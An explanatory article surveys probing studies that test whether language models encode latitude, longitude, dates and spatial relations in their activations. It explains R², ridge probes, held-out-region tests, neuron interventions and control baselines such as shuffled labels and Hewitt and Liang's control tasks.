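# Testing whether learned models represent space, magnitude and temporal order

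## What it means for a model to represent place, quantity and order

A language model is a computer program that continues text using a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the network on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting those numbers until it becomes good at predicting the next word. They don't give it a map, a ruler or a timeline, yet trained models can answer that Lisbon lies west of Madrid, that 800 is more than 90, and that the telegraph came before the telephone. Researchers want to know whether these answers come from something inside the network that works like a map or a timeline, or from a great many separately stored facts and turns of phrase. The same question arises for networks trained on images or on movement through a space.

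Part of the difficulty is the word "represent". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, concede in their review *Use and usability* that no single definition may satisfy everyone, including themselves. Machine-learning engineers often apply the word to any internal state of a network, while many philosophers reserve it for states that serve a particular function.

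### Layers, activations and probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises the lists in a series of stages called *layers*, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In the Llama-2 family of models, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Portugal is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Lisbon".

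Researchers can record all of these numbers if they have the model itself. For commercial models they may not, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. The numbers aren't labelled, so researchers usually use a *probe* to look for a quantity such as latitude in them.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain latitude. She runs several thousand place names with known latitudes through the model and saves each name's activation at a chosen layer. On most of the places, she fits a simple formula, called a probe, which predicts latitude by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant. The fitting procedure picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the true values. She then freezes the weights and tests the probe on the places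 she held back. If it predicts their latitudes well, latitude is *decodable* from that layer. The probe only measures the model's activations and doesn't change the model. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) was the first large study of this kind on locations and dates.

The standard score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

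R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true value, ŷ the probe's prediction for it, and ȳ the mean of the true values. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always predicts the mean, and below 0 if it does worse than that.

The formula is kept simple because a sufficiently powerful decoder can work out the answer itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye, where the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to determine whether someone is looking at a cat, but the brain needs many more stages of processing to extract it. A decoder as elaborate as those later stages could detect cats from the retina's signals by doing that processing itself. A weighted sum can do much less processing, so its success is better evidence that the information was already accessible. This still relies on an assumption about what the rest of the network can read.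 The network may be unable to read information that a weighted sum can extract, or able to read information that a weighted sum misses.

### Four separate claims

The sentence "the model represents latitude" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that latitude is *decodable*. A nurse who sees a racing pulse can guess fairly well that the patient is excited or anxious, because pulse and excitement go together. Baker and colleagues note that heart rate therefore represents excitement in the most permissive sense of the word. But few people would say that the heart contains a picture of anyone's mood. A successful probe establishes the same kind of dependence between a model's internal activity and latitude, and shows that a simple formula can recover one from the other.

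A stronger claim is that the activations are *arranged* like the property, so that nearby towns have nearby activations and relations between towns reappear as relations between activations. A wall map and an atlas index may both contain the position of every town, but the map puts nearby towns close together, while the index orders them by spelling. A probe's score alone does not distinguish these cases. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how it could mislead. If activations only marked which country a place belongs to, a probe could learn each country's latitude from its training examples and use the country labels to produce a respectable world map, but the geography would be in the probe rather than the activations.

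Another criterion is *use*. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines owning a map of Toronto and using it only to soak up spilled milk. The owner is using the paper but not the street plan printed on it. Using it as a map means turning left because it shows a street on the left, and turning right if someone redraws the street on the right. For a network, the corresponding claim is that changing the internal code changes the output in the way the code's content predicts. Decoding alone cannot establish this, since a network may contain a code that can be decoded accurately but that no later computation uses.

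Finally, the arrangement may or may not *carry over* to new items and formats. A child who can multiply can work out 13 × 13, even when the teacher writes it as "thirteen thirteens", but a child who has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 cannot. Yetman uses the multiplication table to illustrate a look-up table, which can return only the answers already put into it. Experimenters test for carry-over by asking about items or wordings that were absent when they fitted the probe or taught the task.

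Good answers on new items do not prove that a model represents place, quantity or order. A model might work out that A came before D by chaining stored links (A before B, B before C, C before D) without placing the four events on a common line. Shah and colleagues make the more general point that when a model reproduces a pattern of human behaviour, this does not identify the mechanism behind it.

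### What place, quantity and order each require

The right arrangement depends on the property. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes scales by which changes to a set of numbers preserve the information they carry. If the numbers only rank things, as with the hardness of minerals, any change that preserves the ranking is harmless, and the scale is *ordinal*. If equal differences must also stay equal, as with calendar dates, one may only change the unit and move the zero, and the scale is *interval*. If ratios must be preserved too, as with weights, counts and lengths of time, one may change the unit but not move the zero, and the scale is *ratio*. The table applies the same test to position on a map and to cycles, which Stevens's scheme does not cover.

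| Property | What an internal code has to preserve | Changes that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Order (ordinal) | What comes before what | Any stretching or squeezing that keeps the sequence |
| Date (interval) | Relative sizes of gaps | New unit, new zero |
| Amount (ratio) | How many times larger one thing is than another | New unit only |
| Position in two dimensions | Relative distances between all pairs of points | Shifting, turning, mirroring or resizing the whole map |
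| Cycle | Neighbours around a loop | New starting point |

Three events show how much separates order from date. Constantinople fell in 1453, a crowd stormed the Bastille in 1789, and astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969. Number the events 1, 2, 3 and the order is right. Number them 1, 2, 100 and it is still right. The first numbering makes the two gaps equal, and the second makes the later gap 98 times the earlier one. In fact the earlier gap is the longer, at 336 years against 180, and nobody could have got that from the order. A new calendar, on the other hand, leaves the gaps alone. Counting from the traditional founding of Rome turns the years into 2206, 2542 and 2722, again 336 and 180 apart. (It also shows why dividing one date by another is pointless: 1969/1453 is about 1.36, while the Roman count gives 1.23 for the same two events.)

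R² can hide this difference. Suppose a probe gets the first and last of these events exactly right and puts the middle one halfway between them, in 1711. Evenly spaced ranks would produce the same result, and R² is 0.96. Suppose instead the probe puts the middle event in 1454. The order is still correct, but R² drops to 0.18. The rank correlation is 1 in both cases. Gurnee and Tegmark report both measures, partly because rank correlation depends only on order while R² also depends on the values. This example has only three points, but the problem is general. Items in a known order with roughly even spacing will give a high R² whether or not the network represents anything like dates, so a claim about intervals needs a direct check on the spacing.

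A representation of quantity must also give "twice as much" a fixed meaning. Going from 10 to 20 and going from 100 to 200 are both doublings, although the second step is ten times as large. A network could space numbers so that equal differences span equal distances, or it could use a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios span equal distances. Both layouts keep the numbers in order, so telling them apart requires measuring the distances between activations.

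Specifying a position takes two numbers. Madrid and New York, for example, are an ocean apart, but their latitudes differ by less than half a degree. A network's internal axes need not run north–south and east–west, however. A rotated map still represents position, and a probe can correct for the rotation when it converts internal coordinates into latitude and longitude.

Months repeat in a cycle, so whether March comes before or after October depends on where one starts counting. If a researcher trains a probe to predict month numbers from 1 to 12, the targets for December and January are the farthest apart, even though the months are adjacent. She can avoid this by placing month k on a circle at the angle 2πk/12 and training the probe to predict the cosine and sine of that angle. Longitude raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since 179° east and 179° west are only two degrees apart.

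All of these checks compare activations to values already established by a clock, a ruler or a count, but domains such as kinship, rank or political position have no such measure.

### Harding's three conditions

Philosophers have tried to say what would justify the stronger uses of "represent". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She states these conditions as experiments and offers them as building blocks that rival theories can share, rather than as a definition.

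*Information* is the condition that probes provide evidence about. It is measured by the mutual information between a property Z and an activation h, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before observing h, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a large network. But a probe's average cross-entropy loss on unseen inputs cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information about Z.

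Showing *use* requires an intervention. The experimenter alters an activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties keep their earlier predictions. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. The kind of change matters, as in Harding's example of a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". Before the intervention, the model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If making the activation ambiguous between singular and plural moves the model to 50% on each, that is evidence of use. If the model moves to 99% on "was" instead, the output may well be worse, but the intervention has altered something other than number. Similarly, if an experimenter makes the latitude of Oslo less certain, a model that uses latitude should become less certain whether Oslo is north of Rome, but should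 still be able to name the country Oslo is in.

*Possible misrepresentation* is the least obvious of the conditions. *Use and usability* explains why it is needed with the example of glasses whose prisms flip the image. The wearer reaches left for a cup that is on her right. Her visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so her mistake cannot be identified from the amount of information alone. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly contrasts a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information about temperature, but the thermometer also has the function of showing the temperature, so it can fail to do so.

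The matching experiment tries to repair a model's error. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher pushes the activation towards "noun", leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the model's judgement improves. The same experiment can be done with geography. Rome is slightly north of New York, and if a model gets this wrong, an experimenter can shift its internal latitude for Rome to the true value. If this corrects the answer, the model had Rome in the wrong place. Otherwise the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the model compares two latitudes.

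No real experiment fully meets these specifications, and Harding presents them as ideals to approximate. An experimenter can try only some of the plausible probes and hold only some other properties steady. This seriously limits tests for place, because latitude correlates with climate, language and country. Harding accepts that when two properties cannot be separated, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Her definitions also assume a finite set of labels, such as noun and verb, so they would need adapting for a continuous quantity like latitude. They do not cover whether the activations are arranged like the property, which has to be tested by comparing distances.

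Yetman accepts much of this but makes two objections. The first is that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help to explain its owner's trips between any two points in the city, and a representation that exists only relative to one task explains too little. This seems right for maps and timelines, where we often want to know whether a single code serves many questions, and it is a reason to insist on testing whether a representation carries over to other tasks. The second objection is to the misrepresentation condition. A map with correct highways and nonsense everywhere else will serve a driver who keeps to the highways, and an accurate map held upside down will reliably get its owner lost, so a map's accuracy does not determine whether its user succeeds. This is a reason not to make misrepresentation part of a definition of representation. It is a much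 weaker objection to the repair experiment, because if moving one city on a model's internal map corrects the model's wrong answers, that is strong evidence that the model was using the map.

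## Decoding places and dates from a model's activations

The most direct way to test whether a language model represents space or time is to try to decode places and dates from its activations. Gurnee and Tegmark did this in 2023 with about 187,000 names and headlines, and later decoding studies build on their work.

### From a list of names to a map

The researcher runs a list of names with known positions or dates through the model one at a time, usually with no other text around them. A name often takes up several tokens, and in models of this kind a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. The activation at "San" could belong to San Diego, San Marino or San Salvador, so she records the activation at the name's last token. Doing this at every layer gives her one table per layer, with a row for each name and a column for each number in the activation.

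She then sets aside some of the names and fits a *ridge regression* to the rest:

Ŵ = argmin_W ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

A is the table of activations, and Y holds the true values, with one column for latitude and one for longitude (or a single column for dates). W holds the probe's weights, and I is the identity matrix. ‖Y − AW‖² is the sum of the squared errors, and minimizing it alone would give ordinary least squares. λ‖W‖² adds a penalty for large weights. If each name had only one activation value, the solution would be w = Σay / (Σa² + λ), so a larger λ would bring the weight closer to zero.

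An activation has thousands of numbers, and some of them will correlate with latitude by chance among the training names. Without a penalty, the probe would rely on these chance correlations and do badly on new names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they predicted the latitude of each training name with a probe fitted to all the others, then kept the λ that gave the smallest errors. They used the names set aside at the start only for the final score.

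### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark built three lists of places and three of dated items. The place lists cover the world, the contiguous United States and New York City, and include lakes, bridges and schools as well as towns. The world list excludes places whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The dated lists cover historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

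Some of the data preparation was meant to stop the probe from scoring well for the wrong reason. The researchers rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of the state. They also put all of an artist's works in either the fitting set or the test set, so that a probe could not use one Queen song to date another.

These are the scores for the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers, at a layer 60% of the way through:

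| List | Items | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 means that the typical error is about 30% of the typical distance from the mean. For New York City the error is about 80%, so the probe locates places within the city very imprecisely. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the many obscure places on that list. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They also rose with model size. The smallest Llama-2 scored 0.219 on New York and 0.564 on headlines.

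The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. Across all three sizes of Llama-2, it never improved R² by more than 0.02 over the linear probe, and on some lists it did worse. So a weighted sum of the activations recovers nearly everything this more flexible decoder could, which suggests that the information is fairly easy to decode.

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little or no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them, and writing the name in capitals also lowered them, but by less. For headlines, the activation at a full stop added to the end worked better than the one at the last word, perhaps because the model gathers a summary of the sentence there.

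### A map made of country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the possibility that the activations encode only each place's country. Hypothetical numbers show how high a probe can score in that case.

Suppose there are nine test towns in three countries. Northland's lie at 55°, 60° and 65° north, Midland's at 35°, 40° and 45°, and Southland's at 15°, 20° and 25°. The activations contain nothing about location except three on–off switches, one per country. After fitting on other towns with the same national averages, the probe predicts 60° for anything in Northland, 40° for Midland and 20° for Southland. Its squared errors on the nine towns add up to 150. The squared distances of the towns from their overall mean of 40° add up to 2,550. So

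R² = 1 − 150/2,550 ≈ 0.94.

This is an excellent score for a probe that gives every town in a country the same latitude.

The held-out block test is meant to catch this. If the researcher leaves all of Northland out of the fitting, its switch is off for every training town, and the ridge penalty keeps the switch's weight at zero. The probe then places the Northland towns at 30°, the average of the other two countries, although they average 60°. A probe that used a true latitude axis would place them close to their true latitudes.

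Gurnee and Tegmark left out each country in turn, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and single years. They measured the results by *proximity error*: for a given place, the share of places whose predictions land closer to its true position than its own prediction does. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random ones average 0.5. They preferred this to kilometres because a 500 km error matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. For the 70-billion model the averages were:

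| List | Block left out | Error with the block in the training data | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubles, so part of the original score depended on having seen other places in the same country. Performance on New York falls close to chance, and its modest R² may reflect little more than which borough a place is in. Performance on dates drops much less, but the training data includes the centuries on either side of most held-out ones, so the probe only has to interpolate, which is easier than placing an unfamiliar country on a map.

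Country labels alone can produce an error below 0.5, so such an error isn't evidence against the country-label explanation. In the invented example, leaving out Northland puts its towns at 30°. The predictions for the three Midland towns (40°) are closer than that to Northland's true position, and those for the three Southland towns (20°) are farther away, so the error, counted over the towns of the other two countries, is 0.5. Leaving out Southland also gives 0.5. Leaving out Midland puts its towns at the average of the other two countries, 40°, which happens to be correct, so the error is 0. The average over the three countries is 0.33, even though the probe has no geographical information about the country it is placing.

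Gurnee and Tegmark's maps of the predictions are better evidence. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, the probe would put every left-out country at the centre of the training data. Its predictions were instead off-centre in roughly the right direction, though not in the right place. So the activations contain some information about where a left-out country is. Gurnee and Tegmark think the model has its own coordinates and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

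They call this weak evidence, since labels needn't follow national borders. If the activations for Norway and Sweden share a "Scandinavian" feature, a probe fitted on Swedish towns gives that feature a northern weight, which moves its predictions for Norway north too. The held-out test rules out labels that stop at the border, but not a hierarchy of regional ones. Gurnee and Tegmark guess at a compromise, in which the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and encodes each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. A more demanding test would be whether the probe can order towns correctly *within* a country it was never fitted on, because a label that covers the whole country is no help there.

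They also left out one type of thing instead of a region, for instance fitting the probe without any natural landmarks and then testing it on them. This checks whether the model has one latitude code for everything or separate codes for cities and lakes. Average error on the world list rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which favours a shared code. For songs, films and books it rose much more, from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high. The probe still got the order right but shifted the dates, possibly because the types are spread unevenly over the decades.

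A probe for the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, which leaves a lot of room for memorising. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also fitted probes to the activations' largest *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, which required 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, rank correlation rose much faster than R². They take this to mean that place and time are among the dozen or so strongest patterns in the activations, and that most of the extra weights convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years. That seems reasonable, but regional labels would also be strong patterns, and they too would give a good rank order before they gave accurate positions.

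### Single neurons that follow place and time

Another way to reduce the probe's contribution is to look for parts of the model that already track place or date. Each layer of Llama-2 contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron computes one number from the activation, then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, back to the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction as a fitted probe. They found several that follow latitude, longitude or date fairly well on their own, across all the types of item in a list. They used the probe to find these neurons, but the neurons' weights came entirely from training the model to predict the next word.

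They then tested one of these neurons in the smallest Llama-2, number 3,610 in layer 19, whose correlation with the release dates of artworks is 0.77. They gave the model a sentence saying that a certain work "was written in 19", so the next digit would give the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and recorded the model's probabilities for that digit. For a famous song, a film and a book, changing this single neuron could change the predicted decade. For comparison, they fixed the activations of nine other neurons from the same layer.

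This is the study's only direct evidence that the model uses what the probe found, and it covers just three works and one neuron. It also shows only that the prediction changed, while the criterion of use requires the predicted decade to move to the one that matches the neuron's new value.

Setting a neuron to zero gives a rougher idea of what it does. Gurnee and Tegmark did this on Wikipedia text and listed the words whose prediction suffered most. When they switched off one space neuron, the worst-affected words included "Europe" after phrases like "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". The loss there rose by 1.97, which on the usual logarithmic scale means that the model gave "Europe" about a seventh of its earlier probability. For another space neuron, the ten worst cases were all about climate, and most were codes for tropical climate types. It's hard to say whether this neuron tracks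 latitude or climate, which is the kind of indeterminacy Harding allows for.

### Axes drawn from a few examples

A ridge probe for the world list can learn from tens of thousands of true coordinates. The method in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) needs only a handful. It uses *text embeddings*, which are single vectors that a model outputs for a whole text. Companies sell these embeddings for use in search engines, and customers can get them without access to the model's internal layers.

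Their method fits no weights. They pick K pairs of examples that lie far apart on the scale of interest, such as three late speeches and three early ones, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and add up the differences:

d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. They rank the texts by this score and compare the ranking with the true order using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

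For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, three pairs gave a τ of 0.79 with one embedding model and 0.59 with another. For famous places, using only their names and two pairs of extreme examples, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude. Four place names are too few to supply a map of the world, so the order must come largely from the embeddings, which answers part of the worry about probes. The results don't show that the embeddings hold coordinates, since an ordering of countries or climate zones would also produce good values of τ. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

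The results for time are also easy to over-read. Feuerstein and colleagues tried the method on a newspaper's world news from May 2020 to October 2025, using one averaged vector per day. Randomly chosen seeds that were sorted into earlier and later days worked far better than seeds assigned without regard to date, so the signal is real. But the resulting axis could only order days that lay between its seeds, not earlier or later ones. They conclude that the axis follows the drift of topics and vocabulary rather than a general idea of time. For example, an axis that runs from pandemic news to war news can date an article from the years in between, but it is of little use for later articles.

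They also looked for signs that longitude closes into a loop. They divided the globe into three arcs, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo and Tokyo to Manhattan, and obtained τ values of 0.788, 0.451 and 0.848. The last arc crosses the 180° line, so its high score shows that the embeddings don't break where the longitude numbering does. Ordering cities within each arc doesn't show whether the arcs join into a circle.

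### Layouts described in the prompt

Everything so far concerns facts in the training text, such as where Budapest is. If a prompt instead describes an arrangement that has never existed, the model can't have stored the answer.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) wrote sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They fitted probes to the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and held out a tenth of the objects for testing. Accuracy was 1.00 at all three layers they report.

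This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the probe only had to name a relation that is written in the sentence. A perfect score may only mean that the activation at the end of the sentence still carries the word "above" from a few tokens earlier. The arrangement of the relations relative to one another is more interesting. If the model has something like a space, the average activation for "above and to the left" should point the same way as the sum of the averages for "above" and "left". In the full activations, the two directions were about 67° apart, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° is no relation. After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few principal components, the gap shrank to about 6°. So the activations do contain a tidy spatial layout, but it occupies only a small part of them.

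They also projected the objects' own activations onto a plane and ran a clustering algorithm, which put 77.5% of the points in a cluster dominated by their own relation. When they added a relation's direction to the final activation, the model produced the word for that relation in 446 of 600 trials. This worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 times in 100 for "behind". Since the added direction comes from sentences containing the word that counts as success, it may make the model output "left" without changing where the model represents the cup.

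An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, set puzzles whose answer is not in any single sentence. In one kind, the prompt gives a chain of relations (B is left of A, C is behind B) and asks where the last object is relative to the first. Another gives a starting direction and a series of turns. The third gives a series of moves, reflections, rotations and rescalings from the point (0, 0, 0) and asks for the final position. The models had to choose from four options in a single token, without working anything out in writing. For each kind of puzzle and each language, An and colleagues fitted linear probes on 2,000 puzzles and tested them on 200. These are the best R² at any layer and the models' own accuracy, for the English puzzles:

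| Quantity decoded | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: R² | Accuracy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 0.37 | 49% | 0.38 | 4% |
| Heading after turns | about 0 | 28% | about 0 | 2% |
| Final coordinates | 0.40 | 62% | 0.39 | 2% |

The scores for position are far below those for real towns, and heading was not decodable at all. There, the Qwen model's accuracy was also close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Results in Chinese and Arabic were similar, with R² between 0.24 and 0.46 for the two kinds of position. An and colleagues describe the scores as peaking in the middle layers and falling sharply before the output, as if the model worked out a position and then partly lost it. Their table bears this out for the Qwen model in the English column, where the peaks are at layers 19 and 20. But for the version of Qwen without instruction training, it puts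 the best layer at 31 for both kinds of position in all three languages. (The paper also disagrees with itself about the final coordinates: one passage gives a peak of about 0.25, the table 0.40.)

The Llama columns illustrate the gap between decoding and use. The probe recovered positions from Llama as well as from Qwen, yet Llama almost never answered correctly. Guessing would have got a quarter of the answers right, so Llama probably failed to produce a valid option letter most of the time, and its accuracy is a poor measure of its spatial understanding.

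An R² of 0.4 is also low enough that simple shortcuts, which involve no internal layout, could account for some of it. One of the example puzzles states that D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B and E is right of D, and asks where E is relative to A. Counting the direction words gives two "behinds", one "left" and one "right". Left and right cancel, leaving "behind", which is correct. In the coordinate puzzles, the prompt lists the correct position along with three altered versions of it, so a probe applied at the end of the prompt could get a rough estimate by averaging the options.

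### Decoding scores and correct answers

If a decodable timeline is useful to a model, models whose timelines can be decoded more accurately should be better at questions about dates. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this across 19 models in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 15,000 questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, in five languages and several date formats, including the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars. For each model, they averaged the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 and fitted a linear probe to predict the year. They did the same for months and days. They call the probes' R² *temporal linearity*.

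Models with higher linearity answered more questions correctly in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and almost absent in Hausa (0.10). Accuracy in Hausa was more closely tied to how models split dates into tokens. For example, "2034" could become four separate digits, and the Hausa month name "Oktoba" three meaningless pieces. Models that broke dates up more did worse at date arithmetic in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97), but this link was much weaker in English (−0.17).

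A regression on all 285,000 answers gave the same result. In English, German and Chinese, linearity predicted correct answers (a coefficient of 0.087) and fragmentation hardly did (0.009). In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation was the stronger predictor (−0.126). Bhatia and colleagues suggest that an orderly internal timeline helps a model only once it can recover the year, month and day from the pieces.

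The linearity score is hard to interpret, however, because the year probe has only 35 points to fit and an activation has thousands of numbers. With that many weights, an unrestricted probe can fit the points perfectly whatever the activations contain. The score therefore depends heavily on how the researchers restricted the probe or tested it on unseen years, and the paper describes neither. More or better training may also explain a correlation across models, by giving a model both a neater timeline and better arithmetic without one causing the other. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are correlational. They propose that realigning a model's internal dates might improve its answers, but they did not test this.

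## Baselines and controls for a probe's score

When a probe has far more weights than examples, as Bhatia and colleagues' year probes did, the fitting procedure alone can produce a high score. Researchers therefore compare the probe's score with the score the same procedure gets on scrambled labels, on an untrained network or on a much simpler model. Each comparison rules out a different explanation, so a probe that passes one may still fail the others.

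### More weights than examples

Suppose two towns have activations of two numbers each, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and latitudes of 50° and 10°. A probe with no constant term fits these latitudes exactly if its weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 50 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 10, which gives −6 and 28. If the latitudes are swapped, the weights 18 and −4 fit the false latitudes just as exactly.

If an activation has at least as many numbers as there are training examples, and no example's activation is a weighted sum of the others, a linear probe can fit any set of labels exactly. Its R² on the training examples is then 1, whatever information the activations contain.

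Testing on held-out names is the main protection against a misleading score, but a probe can still score well by luck if the test set has only twenty names, or if the researcher tries thirty layers and reports the best one. *Shuffled labels* show how much luck can raise the score. The researcher shuffles the latitudes among the names and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with many different shuffles. The real score should be far above the shuffled ones.

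Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, applied this to 3,527 cities and several language models of the time. They shuffled the coordinates ten times and reported how much smaller the probe's error was with the true ones:

error reduction = 1 − (error with true coordinates) / (average error with shuffled coordinates)

Compared with a baseline using shuffled coordinates, a linear probe cut the error by 56% for the large version of Google's BERT and by 36% for OpenAI's GPT-2, but the average errors were still in the thousands of kilometres. Even a probe that could only recognise continents would easily beat this baseline, because shuffling breaks the link between a name and its latitude along with every other link that could help, including country, climate, language and spelling.

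The ratio can also mislead. When Liétard and colleagues predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the largest error of any model but the best error reduction from a linear probe, because its error with shuffled labels was unusually large.

A probe trained on too few examples can miss information that is present in the activations, as well as appear to find information that isn't. *Before the Choice* (2026) probes activations made up of 5,376 numbers each. Its score on one control test rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.75 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852. A researcher who used only 218 examples might have concluded that the activations contained little of the information being tested.

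### Random labels that a probe can learn

A probe can sometimes apply what it memorised in training to the test set when the labels are real, but not when they are fully shuffled, because shuffled labels have no pattern. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could identify a word and output its usual part of speech, even if the activations contained nothing about grammar beyond the word's identity.

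To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it for all of that word's occurrences, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

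A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network can memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its slightly higher accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. With only 10 hidden units, the network still predicted 97.2% of the real tags, but its accuracy on random tags dropped to 80.6%.

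Hewitt and Liang also fitted the linear probe to an untrained network, which took in ELMo's word vectors but mixed them using random weights:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

An untrained network shows how much a probe can get from the input alone. Here the probe gets almost all of its accuracy that way, and ELMo's second layer scores hardly better than the untrained network. But random tags are harder to learn from the second layer than from the untrained network, which suggests that word identities are less accessible in that layer and that the probe relies more on something ELMo learned about grammar.

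A probe on an untrained network would still have access to clues in the spelling of place names. Tokens such as "San" and "ville" affect the activations even when the network's weights are random, and the probe can learn where names containing them are common.

The control task doesn't transfer directly to places, because each name occurs only once. If every town had its own random latitude, no probe could predict the latitude of a new town. The random labels have to attach to something that recurs, most obviously the country. If every town in Norway has one random latitude and every town in Peru another, a probe that reads country labels will do well on new towns. The gap between the probe's score on real latitudes and its score on the random ones would show how much location information it finds beyond the country.

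*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls for a different problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a step of a model's written reasoning will lead to a success. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by identifying the step alone. One control gives all the activations from a step the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the step. Another shuffles the true labels within each step, which preserves only the differences in success rate between steps. All 50 main probes beat this second control, so they were detecting more than which step an activation came from.

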